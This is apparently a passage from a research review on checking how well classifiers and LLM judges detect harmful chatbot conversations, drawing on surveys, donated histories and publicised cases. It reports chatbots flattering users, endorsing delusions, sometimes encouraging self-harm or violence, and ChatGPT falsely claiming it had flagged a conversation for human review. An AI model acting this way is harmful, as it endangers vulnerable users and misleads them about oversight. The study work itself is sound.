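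One partial solution is to ask a random sample of consenting users the same set of questions after each new release. Researchers have already compared ChatGPT histories with answers to the PHQ-8, a shorter version of the PHQ-9. If the classifier's flags doubled after a release while the answers stayed the same, the company would have good reason to suspect that the conversations had changed more than the users had.

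## Comparing labels with users' own reports

Several research groups have asked chatbot users about themselves and compared the answers with labels on the same users' conversations. The answers provide a second measure that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the transcript. Other researchers have looked for users' reports within the transcript or used the ratings people give a conversation. These reports vary widely in how much they reveal about harm.

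### Calling ChatGPT a friend

In November 2024, OpenAI showed some ChatGPT users a pop-up survey with 11 multiple-choice questions about how they saw the chatbot. Phang and colleagues received 4,076 responses, including 1,743 from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. The rest came from a random sample of the feature's users. The researchers then ran their EmoClassifiersV1 on power users' spoken conversations.

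The comparison of survey answers with classifier results was limited to about 400 people who had answered the survey and held more than 80% of their conversations in English. People who agreed with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" triggered the broad classifiers, such as those for loneliness and dependence, in a larger share of their conversations. They also expressed affection, sought support and attributed human qualities to ChatGPT more often.

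This is useful evidence, especially since the researchers had otherwise checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples. But the survey question closely resembles what some of the classifiers detect. Someone who tells ChatGPT that it is their best friend will probably trigger a classifier for affection or human qualities, and will probably also agree in the survey that it is a friend. The result shows that people who call ChatGPT a friend when asked also tend to treat it as one. This supports using the classifiers to describe conversations, but it does not show that they detect harm, because a person can consider a chatbot a friend and be perfectly well.

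Phang and colleagues suggest that such cues can be useful signals of users' well-being. The survey gives only weak support for this, because it mainly measured whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) criticizes researchers for writing a single question of their own when an established questionnaire exists. A standard questionnaire on emotional dependence would have been a better check on the dependence classifier.

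The 400 people were also unusual in that they were very heavy users who chose to answer a pop-up. The pop-up appeared only on the ChatGPT website, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. People with no strong feelings about ChatGPT may have closed the survey. That would leave only people who were very attached or firmly unattached, which would make the classifiers look better at telling the two apart. The number who agreed was probably also small. If it was 15%, the result depends on about 60 people.

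### Three measures of companionship

Surveys and transcripts can give very different estimates of how common something is. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Of these, 237 also donated their chats, which totaled 4,664 sessions. The researchers measured companionship in three ways.

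| Measure of companionship | Result |
|---|---|
| The user chose it from a list as their main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of participants |
| The user described the relationship with words like "friend" or "romantic partner" | 51.0% of participants |
| A language model labeled at least one of the user's donated conversations as companionship | 92.9% of donors |

People who come to Character.AI for entertainment may still end up confiding in a character, so the survey question could miss a lot of real companionship. But the last measure is very easy to satisfy. The donors shared about 20 sessions each on average. If every donor had shared exactly 20, a model that wrongly labeled 12% of sessions would find "companionship" in about 92% of histories even if there were none. (The paper also reports that 47.8% of people who had not chosen companionship as their main reason had such a conversation.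 That is compatible with 92.9% overall only if about 86% of the donors had chosen it.)

Companionship was, however, associated with lower well-being on every measure the researchers used, after they controlled for how intensively people used chatbots. For the transcript measure, they used the share of a person's chats that involved companionship, which avoids the problem with counting a single conversation. These associations are the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl wanted, but they don't show that companionship with a chatbot made anyone unhappy. Zhang and colleagues point out that unhappy people may be more likely to seek it.

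### 766 donated histories

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing so far to a clinical validation study. The researchers recruited 766 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person donated their ChatGPT history, for a total of 187,093 conversations, and completed the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. The researchers compared the 195 people who scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for at least moderate symptoms, with the 571 who scored lower. The PHQ-8 leaves out the PHQ-9's question about thoughts of death and self-harm, so it can't be used to validate a label for suicidal intent.

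In this table, the effect size is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group.

| Measure | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with negative self-focus, such as self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.45 |
| Conversations about loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% | 0.38 |
| Conversations about interpersonal problems | 2.2% | 4.4% | 0.37 |
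| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% | 0.36 |
| Conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% | 0.36 |

The labels are clearly related to symptoms, since people with higher symptom scores had almost three times the share of conversations labeled as negative self-focus. But these conversations were rare in both groups, at about two per 100 for people with higher scores and fewer than one per 100 for those below the threshold. If all 766 people had contributed the same number of conversations, about half of the conversations labeled as negative self-focus would have come from the 195 people with higher scores and half from the rest.

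The time of day separated the groups as well as the mental health label did, and it requires no judge. This may be partly because poor sleep is a symptom on the PHQ-8. Any company that wants to show that a language model's labels are useful should compare them with simple measures like time of day.

A language model, gpt-4o-mini, produced the labels in the first four rows. Nobody checked them against human ratings, and Sehgal and colleagues call them exploratory and unvalidated. The differences between the groups are some evidence that the labels capture distress, but they can't show how often the model mislabeled a conversation. Random errors would have made the differences smaller, but systematic errors could have made them larger, for instance if people with depression write in a style that the model mislabels as self-blame.

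The periods also don't match, because the PHQ-8 covers only the past two weeks, while half of the histories included at least 13 months in which the person had used ChatGPT. Sehgal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the two weeks before the survey. The gap in negative self-focus widened to 0.9% against 3.4%, but the effect size fell to 0.30, since people had a median of only seven conversations in that time and their shares varied a lot. It is unclear from these data whether the labels track a person's current state or mostly identify people who often feel low.

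### How well the histories predicted symptoms

Sehgal and colleagues also tried to predict who had scored 10 or more. Their best predictor had an AUROC (the same measure as the AUC in the previous section) of 0.591, not much better than the chance level of 0.5. At the standard cut-off, its precision was 0.341 and its recall was 0.487. These figures imply roughly the following results.

| | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | PHQ-8 below 10 | Total |
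|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 184 | 279 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 387 | 487 |
| Total | 195 | 571 | 766 |

Of the 766 people, 195 (25.5%) had high scores. The predictor flagged 279 people, of whom 95 (34.1%) had high scores, compared with about 71 if the same number had been chosen at random. It correctly left 387 of the 571 people without high scores unflagged, a specificity of about 68%. In a population where 10% of people had high scores, only about 14% of its flags would be correct. Sehgal and colleagues reasonably conclude that it is too weak for screening.

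The predictor counted the words that users wrote in categories such as pronouns, anxiety and work, and combined the counts in a statistical formula. It didn't use the language model's labels or analyze the meaning of conversations, so this result is not a test of harm classifiers. The counts for "My sister says she is worthless" and "I say I am worthless" would be quite similar. The researchers tried nine combinations of text and word features, and 0.591 was the best result, so it may slightly overstate the predictor's performance.

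A predictor based on the labels might do better, but perhaps not by much. If people's shares of conversations with negative self-focus followed a bell curve, an effect size of 0.45 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.62. This is only a rough guide, because many people must have had no such conversations and the real shares are probably far from a bell curve. Nobody appears to have run the more relevant test, in which a judge rates each history against written criteria for vulnerability and researchers compare the ratings with the questionnaire.

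The sample also limits the result, because it included only people who had taken part in at least 10 earlier Prolific studies and were willing to share their ChatGPT history. People with the most painful conversations may have been the least willing to share them, or may have deleted them first. If so, the labels might separate the groups better among ordinary users than they did here.

### Distress before the chat and harm from it

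Suppose a woman has been depressed for a year. One night she tells a chatbot that she feels worthless, and it agrees and says her friends would be better off without her. She stops answering their calls. A study that compares labels with survey answers can easily confuse three separate things: her depression before that night, the distress she expressed in the conversation, and the harm the chatbot did.

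The PHQ-8 measures symptoms whatever their cause, so a person who had them before ever using ChatGPT gets the same score as one whose symptoms began after a bad conversation. The label records what the person wrote, which also depends on how willing they are to confide in a chatbot. The judge has not necessarily made an error if a depressed man who uses ChatGPT only for spreadsheets has a high score and no labels, or if someone in good health who has just been through a breakup has a low score and several labels.

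A label can be associated with depression even if the chatbot harms nobody. In an invented example, 250 of 1,000 users were already depressed, and a judge flags 40% of them and 20% of the others for expressing distress.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Share depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 150 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 150 | 600 | 20% |

Flagged users are twice as likely to be depressed. If their conversations helped, and 20 of the 100 depressed users whom the judge flagged recovered, the share of flagged users with depression would fall from 40% to 32%, still well above 20%. A researcher who surveyed everyone afterward would find the label associated with depression and might blame the chatbot, even though the conversations had helped.

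OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab provides direct evidence that earlier distress affects the labels. People who were lonelier at the start triggered the classifiers more often. Phang and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in the person's life were responsible when heavy users' conversations became more emotional over time.

These comparisons suit some labels better than others. A label for severe vulnerability should correlate with PHQ-8 scores, and a company should worry if it doesn't. Reality distortion potential is mainly about the chatbot's replies, so there is much less reason to expect it to correlate with the user's symptoms.

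Sehgal and colleagues had gpt-4o-mini rate sycophancy in ChatGPT's replies, using eight questions adapted from *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire validated by its developers, though not for gpt-4o-mini. It rated ChatGPT's uncritical agreement slightly higher for people with more symptoms (1.58 against 1.42 on a five-point scale), but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for topic, model version and other factors. ChatGPT recommended professional help in roughly 16% to 17% of health conversations in both groups. The groups differed much more in what they wrote to ChatGPT than in the replies they received. Replies that were similar for both groups could still have been harmful.

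### Regret and action inside the transcript

Some users report harm in the conversation itself. Sharma and colleagues give "you made me do stupid things" as one example. Such a message is more direct evidence of harm caused by a chatbot than any depression score, because the user says what happened and blames the chatbot for it. The user may be wrong, since a relationship that ended after a message drafted by Claude, for example, may have been ending anyway.

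Sharma and colleagues' markers of actualized harm are based on statements like this. The judge flagged about 720 cases of reality distortion (0.048% of conversations) and 270 of action distortion (0.018%). Reality distortion counted if the user clearly adopted a false belief because of the chatbot or acted on one, even if they were happy about it. Action distortion counted only if the user did something because of the chatbot and also expressed regret, resentment or a recognition that it didn't reflect their own judgment. Someone who let Claude write a breakup message and never had second thoughts would not count. The rates therefore don't show that false beliefs are a more common harm than inauthentic actions.

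The researchers think both rates are probably lower bounds, mainly because many users never notice the harm or never come back to report it. The judge was also told to answer "unknown" unless the transcript contained concrete evidence, and not to count polite replies like "that makes sense" as a change of belief. The percentage of users who regretted an action and said so in the same conversation is unknown, but if it were only 5%, the 270 cases would represent 5,400.

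But the rates are a lower bound only if the judge missed more cases than it wrongly flagged. If it wrongly found a marker in 10% of the 7,200 conversations with at least moderate potential for reality distortion, and in 2% of the 13,172 for action distortion, false alarms would account for nearly all of the reported cases. The researchers' limited check of the markers can't rule out error rates this high.

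### Why the markers can't validate the label

Testing ratings of distortion potential against the markers is partly circular, because both come from the same text. Even if conversations with higher ratings contained more signs of harm, that alone would not show that the ratings predict actual harm.

The published criteria for potential and actualized distortion overlap. The instructions describe severe reality distortion potential as the chatbot confirming a delusion while the user rarely or never objects. One marker of actualized reality distortion is a delusional user saying that such confirmation strengthened their belief. Both ratings are therefore more likely when the user enthusiastically agrees with the chatbot and less likely when the user argues back. Similarly, regretting one's reliance on the AI counts as a marker of actualized action distortion, so dependent users will have more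 markers partly by definition.

Another problem is that the judge never looked for markers in conversations it had rated "none" or "mild", so every marker it found was in a conversation it had rated as having at least moderate potential. This would have been true even if its ratings were random. If a user wrote that they had quit their job on Claude's advice and regretted it, but the judge had rated the conversation "mild", that case would not appear in the results.

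Researchers could fix some of this fairly cheaply:

- They could look for markers in a random sample of conversations with low ratings, to find out whether markers are really less common there.
- They could cut each long conversation in two, have one judge rate the potential from the first part, and have people look for regret or action in the second part without seeing the rating.

If the conversation were cut before the user expressed regret, the judge couldn't base its label on that regret. The test would then be a modest prediction instead of a circular one, but it would still miss users who never expressed their regret.

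Researchers studying social media have often decided who was depressed from users' online behavior, such as writing "I have depression" or joining a forum on the subject. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) compared three signals of this kind with clinical assessments of patients in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*. According to *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025), models trained on the signals did well on similar data but poorly on the patients. The models had presumably learned how people write when they discuss depression publicly, which many people with depression never do. A harm classifier tuned to find expressions of regret could likewise become very good at recognizing users who talk about their regrets but miss harmed users who don't.

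### Thumbs-up for distorting conversations

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion potential, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Topic alone doesn't explain the difference, as it might if programmers were giving a thumbs down to code that didn't work, because the researchers found consistent patterns across topics.

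They used the ratings to find out whether training a model on users' approval might encourage distortion, not to validate their labels. The result is a good reason to worry that it could, but it isn't conclusive, because people choose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Satisfaction ratings can't validate a label for reality distortion, however many a company has. Many flagged users will be pleased whether the label is accurate, because the chatbot has told them they were right, or inaccurate, because the judge simply flags warm, agreeable conversations. A low rating is just as hard to interpret, since it might come from a user who spotted the chatbot's mistake. Because no pattern of ratings would clearly count against the label, none can count strongly in its favor.

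Among conversations with markers of actual harm, the share of thumbs-up was above average where the markers indicated reality distortion, which suggests that these users didn't know they had been misled. The share was well below average for actualized action distortion and value judgment distortion. (The judge evidently found some cases of the latter in this dataset, although it had found none in the main sample.) Both labels usually require the user to express regret, so the low ratings mostly confirm that people who say they are unhappy also give a thumbs down.

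Other research suggests that people can like a chatbot that is bad for them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* describes an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones, but talking to the sycophantic ones made their attitudes more extreme. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions during the study. A positive rating of the chatbot would not have revealed either effect.

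The timing of a user's report also matters. A user may give a thumbs up to a message Claude has written for an estranged parent before the parent has read it. Asking again a week later would be a much better test for action distortion, because by then the user would know how the parent had replied and whether the message still felt like their own. It would help less with reality distortion, which users often don't notice.

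## Testing classifiers on cases where harm is known

Researchers can also test a classifier on the past conversations of people known to have come to harm. If it flags 16 of 20 such people, its sensitivity is about 80%, at least for people like them. But a classifier that flagged everyone would catch all 20. Researchers can't estimate specificity or positive predictive value from harmed people alone, because both depend on how often the classifier flags people who came to no harm.

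Researchers usually know that someone came to harm but not which conversations contributed, so they also need a rule for when to count a person as flagged. The simplest rule is to count anyone with at least one flagged conversation, but heavy users are then more likely to be flagged by mistake because they have more conversations. High sensitivity among these users may therefore be very weak evidence that the classifier detects harmful conversations.

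### Nineteen people with delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group, and journalists referred others. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

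The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for what a single message might contain, such as the user expressing suicidal thoughts or the chatbot claiming to be sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message from 0 to 10 on the relevant codes, with only the three previous messages as context. A code applied if the score reached a cutoff, usually 7 but 9 for codes about self-harm and violence.

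This table shows some of the most informative codes. The frequencies are averages across participants, and each kappa is based on only 20 messages.

| Code | Share of messages | Kappa, model and human majority | Kappa among humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% of the chatbot's | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Chatbot claims grand significance for the user or the chat | 37.5% of the chatbot's | 0.24 | 0.17 |
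| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of the chatbot's | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of the chatbot's | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% of the user's | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| User expresses isolation | 1.6% of the user's | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Across all 28 codes, the model agreed with the majority of three human raters at a kappa of 0.566, and the humans agreed with one another at 0.613. Moore and colleagues call these figures comparable, but the comparison somewhat favors the model, because a majority of three people is less noisy than any one of them and so should be easier to agree with.

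Half of the 560 messages in this check were ones the model had already flagged. The other half were chosen at random, and they give a better idea of how accurate the frequencies are. In the random half, the model applied the code in question to 49 messages and the human majority applied it to 25. Both applied it to only 19. If the model made errors at the same rate in the full logs, the true frequencies would average about half of the published ones, although the error certainly varies from code to code. Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

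They treated two sensitive codes more carefully, with two researchers reading every message the model had flagged. The researchers confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. After violent thoughts, it encouraged violence in a third of cases. (Moore and colleagues also give this last figure as 17%, probably by mistake, since 16.7% is the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.)

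Only three of the 19 participants had five or more confirmed or flagged messages about suicide. Such messages made up about 0.02% of the total, below OpenAI's estimate of 0.05% for all ChatGPT messages, although OpenAI used a wider definition. A company that looked only for talk of suicide would probably have missed most of these people.

The study can't fairly estimate sensitivity for delusions, because the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of them. The sample therefore leaves out harmed people whose delusions never appeared in their chats, or who were harmed in some other way. The researchers also developed the codes from the same logs, so a good fit is expected. A proper test would apply the finished codes to logs from new people.

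The study also has no comparison group. Of the chats whose model the researchers could identify, 81% were with GPT-4o, which was known for flattering its users and may have affirmed them in 65% of its messages whether or not they had delusions. Moore and colleagues warn that several of their codes describe things that also happen in conversations without delusions, and that they designed the codes to characterize these logs, not to distinguish them from ordinary ones. A fantasy novelist's chat, for example, could also be full of awakenings and cosmic destinies.

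### A million words from one user

*An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025) describes Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness. Over about 300 hours in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. He stopped believing this after about three weeks, partly because he consulted another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

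Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts from Brooks and analyzed them in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He reports that OpenAI's own safety classifiers, which it had released as part of its research with MIT, repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. According to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique.

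These are shares of messages, so they aren't high just because the conversation was long. They show that the classifiers could detect the chatbot's behavior in at least one serious case. Adler concludes that anyone at OpenAI who had used the tools could have seen the warning signs. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations were with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

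The 85% rate does not show whether the classifiers could have picked Brooks out from other users. If ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with nearly everyone in May 2025, that rate would be a good reason to fix the model but would not identify who was in danger. Even if only one unharmed user in 1,000 had a rate that high, an alert at 85% would flag about 800,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. OpenAI could have checked how common such rates were by running the same classifiers on a random sample of conversations from that month.

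One detected case also provides almost no information about sensitivity. A classifier that catches only 5% of such cases has a 5% chance of catching the first one tested.

Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team several times about the "severe psychological impact" on him and offered his transcripts. The team replied with generic advice, such as how to change the name ChatGPT called him. Companies may therefore have more outcome data than their research suggests. OpenAI could have collected reports like his, asked the users for permission, and checked whether its classifiers had flagged their conversations.

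### Flags before a death

You can't tell from a transcript what a company's own systems flagged at the time. ChatGPT told Brooks that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that people would review the conversation, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot had no such ability. Court filings can contain better evidence, but their claims may be unproven.

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 at the age of 16. In their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI (2025), his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that the company's moderation system scored every message and image in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. The system allegedly gave 181 of these a confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. According to the complaint, flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

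If these figures are correct, even a strict 90% threshold would have identified Adam as a user at risk. But the Raines also allege that the system gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last image he uploaded, a few hours before his mother found him. The image showed the means of suicide. A test that checked only whether the system had ever flagged him would count this case as a success, although the system had missed the most urgent sign.

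The timing of a flag can matter as much as whether one appears. Nolan describes Alex Taylor, a man with schizoaffective and bipolar disorders whom police shot dead in April 2025. ChatGPT reportedly seemed to encourage his delusions and anger at first, and its safety filters activated only later in the conversation. A useful study would therefore report how many people a classifier flagged one day, one week and one month before the harm.

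The scores' significance also depends on when they were calculated. The Raines say that OpenAI's systems recorded them during the conversations. If their lawyers instead ran the moderation tool on the transcripts afterward, the scores would show what the tool could detect but not what the company knew.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts beginning several years before he used it. This dispute matters more for liability than for the classifier, because a flag for suicide risk is correct if the person is in danger, whatever the cause. A long history of suicidal thoughts would be another reason to expect a good classifier to flag him. The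 cause matters much more for a label like reality distortion potential, which concerns what the chatbot may do to the user.

Even if every allegation is true, the complaint can't show how useful the flags would have been as a warning. That depends on how many other users had 23 high-confidence flags and came to no harm, a number that OpenAI could work out but the Raines could not.

### Outcomes without transcripts

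Hospitals and support groups often know what happened to people but not what their chatbots wrote. In Denmark, researchers searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". PsyPost reports that the search found 181 notes on 126 patients, which two researchers read independently before settling their disagreements. Chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for 38 of the patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The most common problem was worsened delusions, in 11 cases.

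The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, which matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users with possible psychosis or mania only by coincidence. The Danish figure covers psychiatric patients over nearly three years and includes only cases that a clinician thought to write down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg" and attributes part of their increase to greater awareness among staff. The researchers stress that the study doesn't prove that chatbots made anyone's condition worse.

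*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026) covers 73 patients with psychosis whose notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center mentioned AI. Three raters judged that 28 of these patients had "AI psychosis" and that 17 had used AI without apparent harm. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but nothing in their notes showed that they had talked to a chatbot. A classifier may have no conversations to examine for this last group, so a study that counted them as missed cases would underestimate the classifier's sensitivity.

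About 61% of the patients with AI psychosis were having their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in the other two groups. If this holds elsewhere, a classifier that relies on users mentioning an existing diagnosis will miss many of the people it is most important to find.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), a study from King's College London, examined 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project. Of these, 95 came from the affected people and 90 from relatives, partners or friends. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each report. They found social isolation in 56.8% of reports, relationship breakdown in 33.0% and job loss in 16.8%. Four reports described a death by suicide.

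The raters judged delusions to be clearly present in 102 reports, or 55.1%. The other 83 reports described harm without a clear delusion, which suggests that Moore and colleagues may have missed important cases by excluding such logs. The raters' agreement on delusions was only moderate (kappa = 0.52), partly because short accounts often didn't describe how firmly the person held a belief.

Both studies found that many users believed their chatbot was conscious. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were independent, because the same support group supplied all of the King's reports and many of the chat logs. Some people could be in both studies.

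None of these three sets of cases can be used to test a classifier, because the researchers had no transcripts to run it on. Asking clinicians about the conversations wouldn't replace the transcripts. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that clinicians sometimes know that a patient uses a chatbot but not what the patient has told it. The cases do show which harms a test should include, and some of the people involved might agree to donate their conversations.

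### How cases come to light

Newspapers are more likely to cover cases that are dramatic and well documented. They are more likely to report on a man who spends 300 hours telling a chatbot that he is saving the world than on one who gradually stops seeing his friends. Publicized cases therefore probably contain more obvious warning signs than typical ones, so testing a classifier on them is likely to overstate its sensitivity (the spectrum effect described earlier).

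Self-reports leave out people who don't realize that anything is wrong. In the King's study, loss of insight was 37.9 percentage points more common in reports by relatives and friends than in first-hand reports. Morrin and colleagues point out that people in a delusional episode may not recognize it, but relatives may also be more likely to report severe cases. Collecting both kinds of report helps, but a person who lives alone and still believes the chatbot may have nobody to report the harm.

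Self-selection also affects which conversations researchers see. Five of the 19 logs in the study by Moore and colleagues contained only one conversation. If those participants sent the conversation they found most disturbing, their logs would be easier to classify than their full histories.

Because of hindsight bias, raters who know how a case turned out tend to think the signs were obvious beforehand. A rater who knows that a user later attempted suicide may read "I'm done with all this" as a warning, while a rater who doesn't know may assume the user is complaining about homework. If the informed rater's labels become the reference standard, a classifier that doesn't flag the message will seem to have missed a sign that nobody could have recognized at the time.

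Researchers can measure this bias by giving the same transcripts to two groups of raters and telling only one group what happened. If the informed group rates 70% of the transcripts as severe and the other group rates 45% as severe, knowing the outcome raised that share by about 25 percentage points.

LLM judges may have a similar problem. Newspapers covered Brooks's story widely, so a newer model may have learned from its training data how it ended. Removing his name might not help, because the transcript would still contain the mathematical formula and the threat to the world. Before using a publicized transcript, researchers could ask the judge whether it recognizes the case, and they should rely mainly on cases that have never been in the news.

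### A case-control study

A case-control study would add the missing comparison with unharmed users. It could work like this:

1. Researchers define the harm without using the transcripts, for example as a first psychotic episode that a clinician has diagnosed, and recruit people who have had it.
2. For each of them, they recruit several people who had not had the outcome by the same date, and who match on age, prior mental illness and amount of chatbot use.
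3. They publish the classifier's prompt, its cutoff and the rule for flagging a user before they look at any of the transcripts.
4. They remove everything written after the harm began, along with names and other clues to the outcome, and mix the two groups together.
5. The classifier and human raters label the transcripts without knowing who came to harm.

Matching on prior illness matters because illness can lead both to alarming conversations and to later harm. Other causes, such as drug use, may matter too. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot use was one of several interacting factors in the psychosis, and not the main cause. Such a patient's conversations might be very different from those of healthy people who took no drugs, even if the chatbot had done no harm.

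The comparison group should also be people who used the same chatbot in the same months as those who were harmed. In the King's data, most reported harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. If the unharmed people used a later model, the classifier might separate the two groups by the chatbot's style alone.

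Matching on amount of use is harder. Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as they otherwise did, so heavy users may have more of these messages partly because their conversations are longer. Without matching, a label for romantic attachment could be picking out heavy users. But heavy use may also be part of how a chatbot harms people. If a chatbot's flattery leads someone to talk to it all night, and the lack of sleep contributes to psychosis, then comparing that person with unharmed people who also talked all night would hide some of the effect. A reasonable compromise is to match on use from several months earlier, before the problem began.

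Testing a classifier on cases where harm is known requires knowing roughly when the harm began. Only 86 of the 185 King's reports gave a month and year, so researchers would need to interview people or check medical records. The transcripts should also cover more than the last few days before a crisis, since a crisis can build up over weeks.

The study would need a second comparison group, drawn at random from all users. The table gives invented results.

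| Group | People | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed users | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Unharmed users matched on illness and use | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Random users, nearly all unharmed | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |

The classifier's sensitivity is 60%, give or take about 10 percentage points. It flags harmed people 60 times as often as random users, but only three times as often as people who were just as ill and used chatbots just as much without coming to harm (60% versus 20%). Much of what it detects is therefore illness or heavy use. The second comparison is better evidence that the conversations themselves contain warning signs.

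The random group is the right one for estimating false alarms in a system that screens everybody. If 1 user in 1,000 comes to harm, about 6% of the people the system flags will be users who come to harm. Using the matched group's false alarm rate of 20% would give 0.3% instead, which is far too pessimistic for ordinary users but closer to what a service for people with severe mental illness might expect.

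A psychiatric service would be a good place to recruit. Staff could ask every new patient about chatbot use and invite every user to donate their chat histories, whether or not they blame the chatbot for anything. The 17 Vanderbilt patients who used AI without apparent harm are the kind of people the matched group needs. Recruiting harmed people from a support group and everyone else from a survey website would be easier, but any difference in their transcripts might then come from how they were recruited.

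Patients who agree to donate their conversations may differ from those who refuse, and people who have died can't consent, although their families sometimes can. Following users forward from when their conversations are labeled would avoid some of these problems, but it would take far more people and much longer. A hospital could begin a case-control study with patients it has already treated, as long as they haven't deleted their conversations.

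## Following users after their conversations are labelled

In a follow-up study, researchers label conversations first and then track what happens to the users. This is the most direct test of whether a label predicts harm, because nobody knows the outcome when the judge assigns the label. Nobody appears to have done this for a label like severe reality distortion potential. But researchers have followed chatbot users for a month in one study and a year in another, and a third group is collecting transcripts from psychiatric patients.

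### A month with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the month-long trial. Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people, gave them special ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 people who completed the study had 31,857 conversations. The full results are in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

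The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of ChatGPT with three tasks. One version used text, one spoke in a formal, distant voice, and one spoke in a warm, expressive voice. The tasks were to discuss a set personal topic each day, a set impersonal topic, or anything at all. Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

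After adjusting for how long people used the chatbot, Fang and colleagues found that people given either voice were only about 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people given text, on a scale from 1 to 4. The adjustment is questionable because it removes any effect the voice had by keeping people talking longer. People given the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people given text.

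People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the month, and they socialized less. But the researchers didn't randomize how much people used it, and those who socialized less at the start tended to use it slightly more. On average, participants became less lonely and socialized less, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so these changes could have been due to the time of year.

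The EmoClassifiersV1 labels were more common among heavy users and among people who were lonely at the start. They showed no similar relationship with early scores for emotional dependence, even though one of the classifiers is for dependence. However, the average dependence score was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so there may have been too little dependence to detect.

None of this tests whether the labels predict harm. The researchers randomized the voice and the topic. They did not randomize whether the chatbot confirmed a delusion or encouraged someone to leave a spouse, which would have been unethical. The labelled conversations also took place during the same 28 days over which the outcomes developed. Lonely people triggered more labels from the start and mostly stayed lonely, so the labels would be associated with loneliness at the end even if the conversations had no effect.

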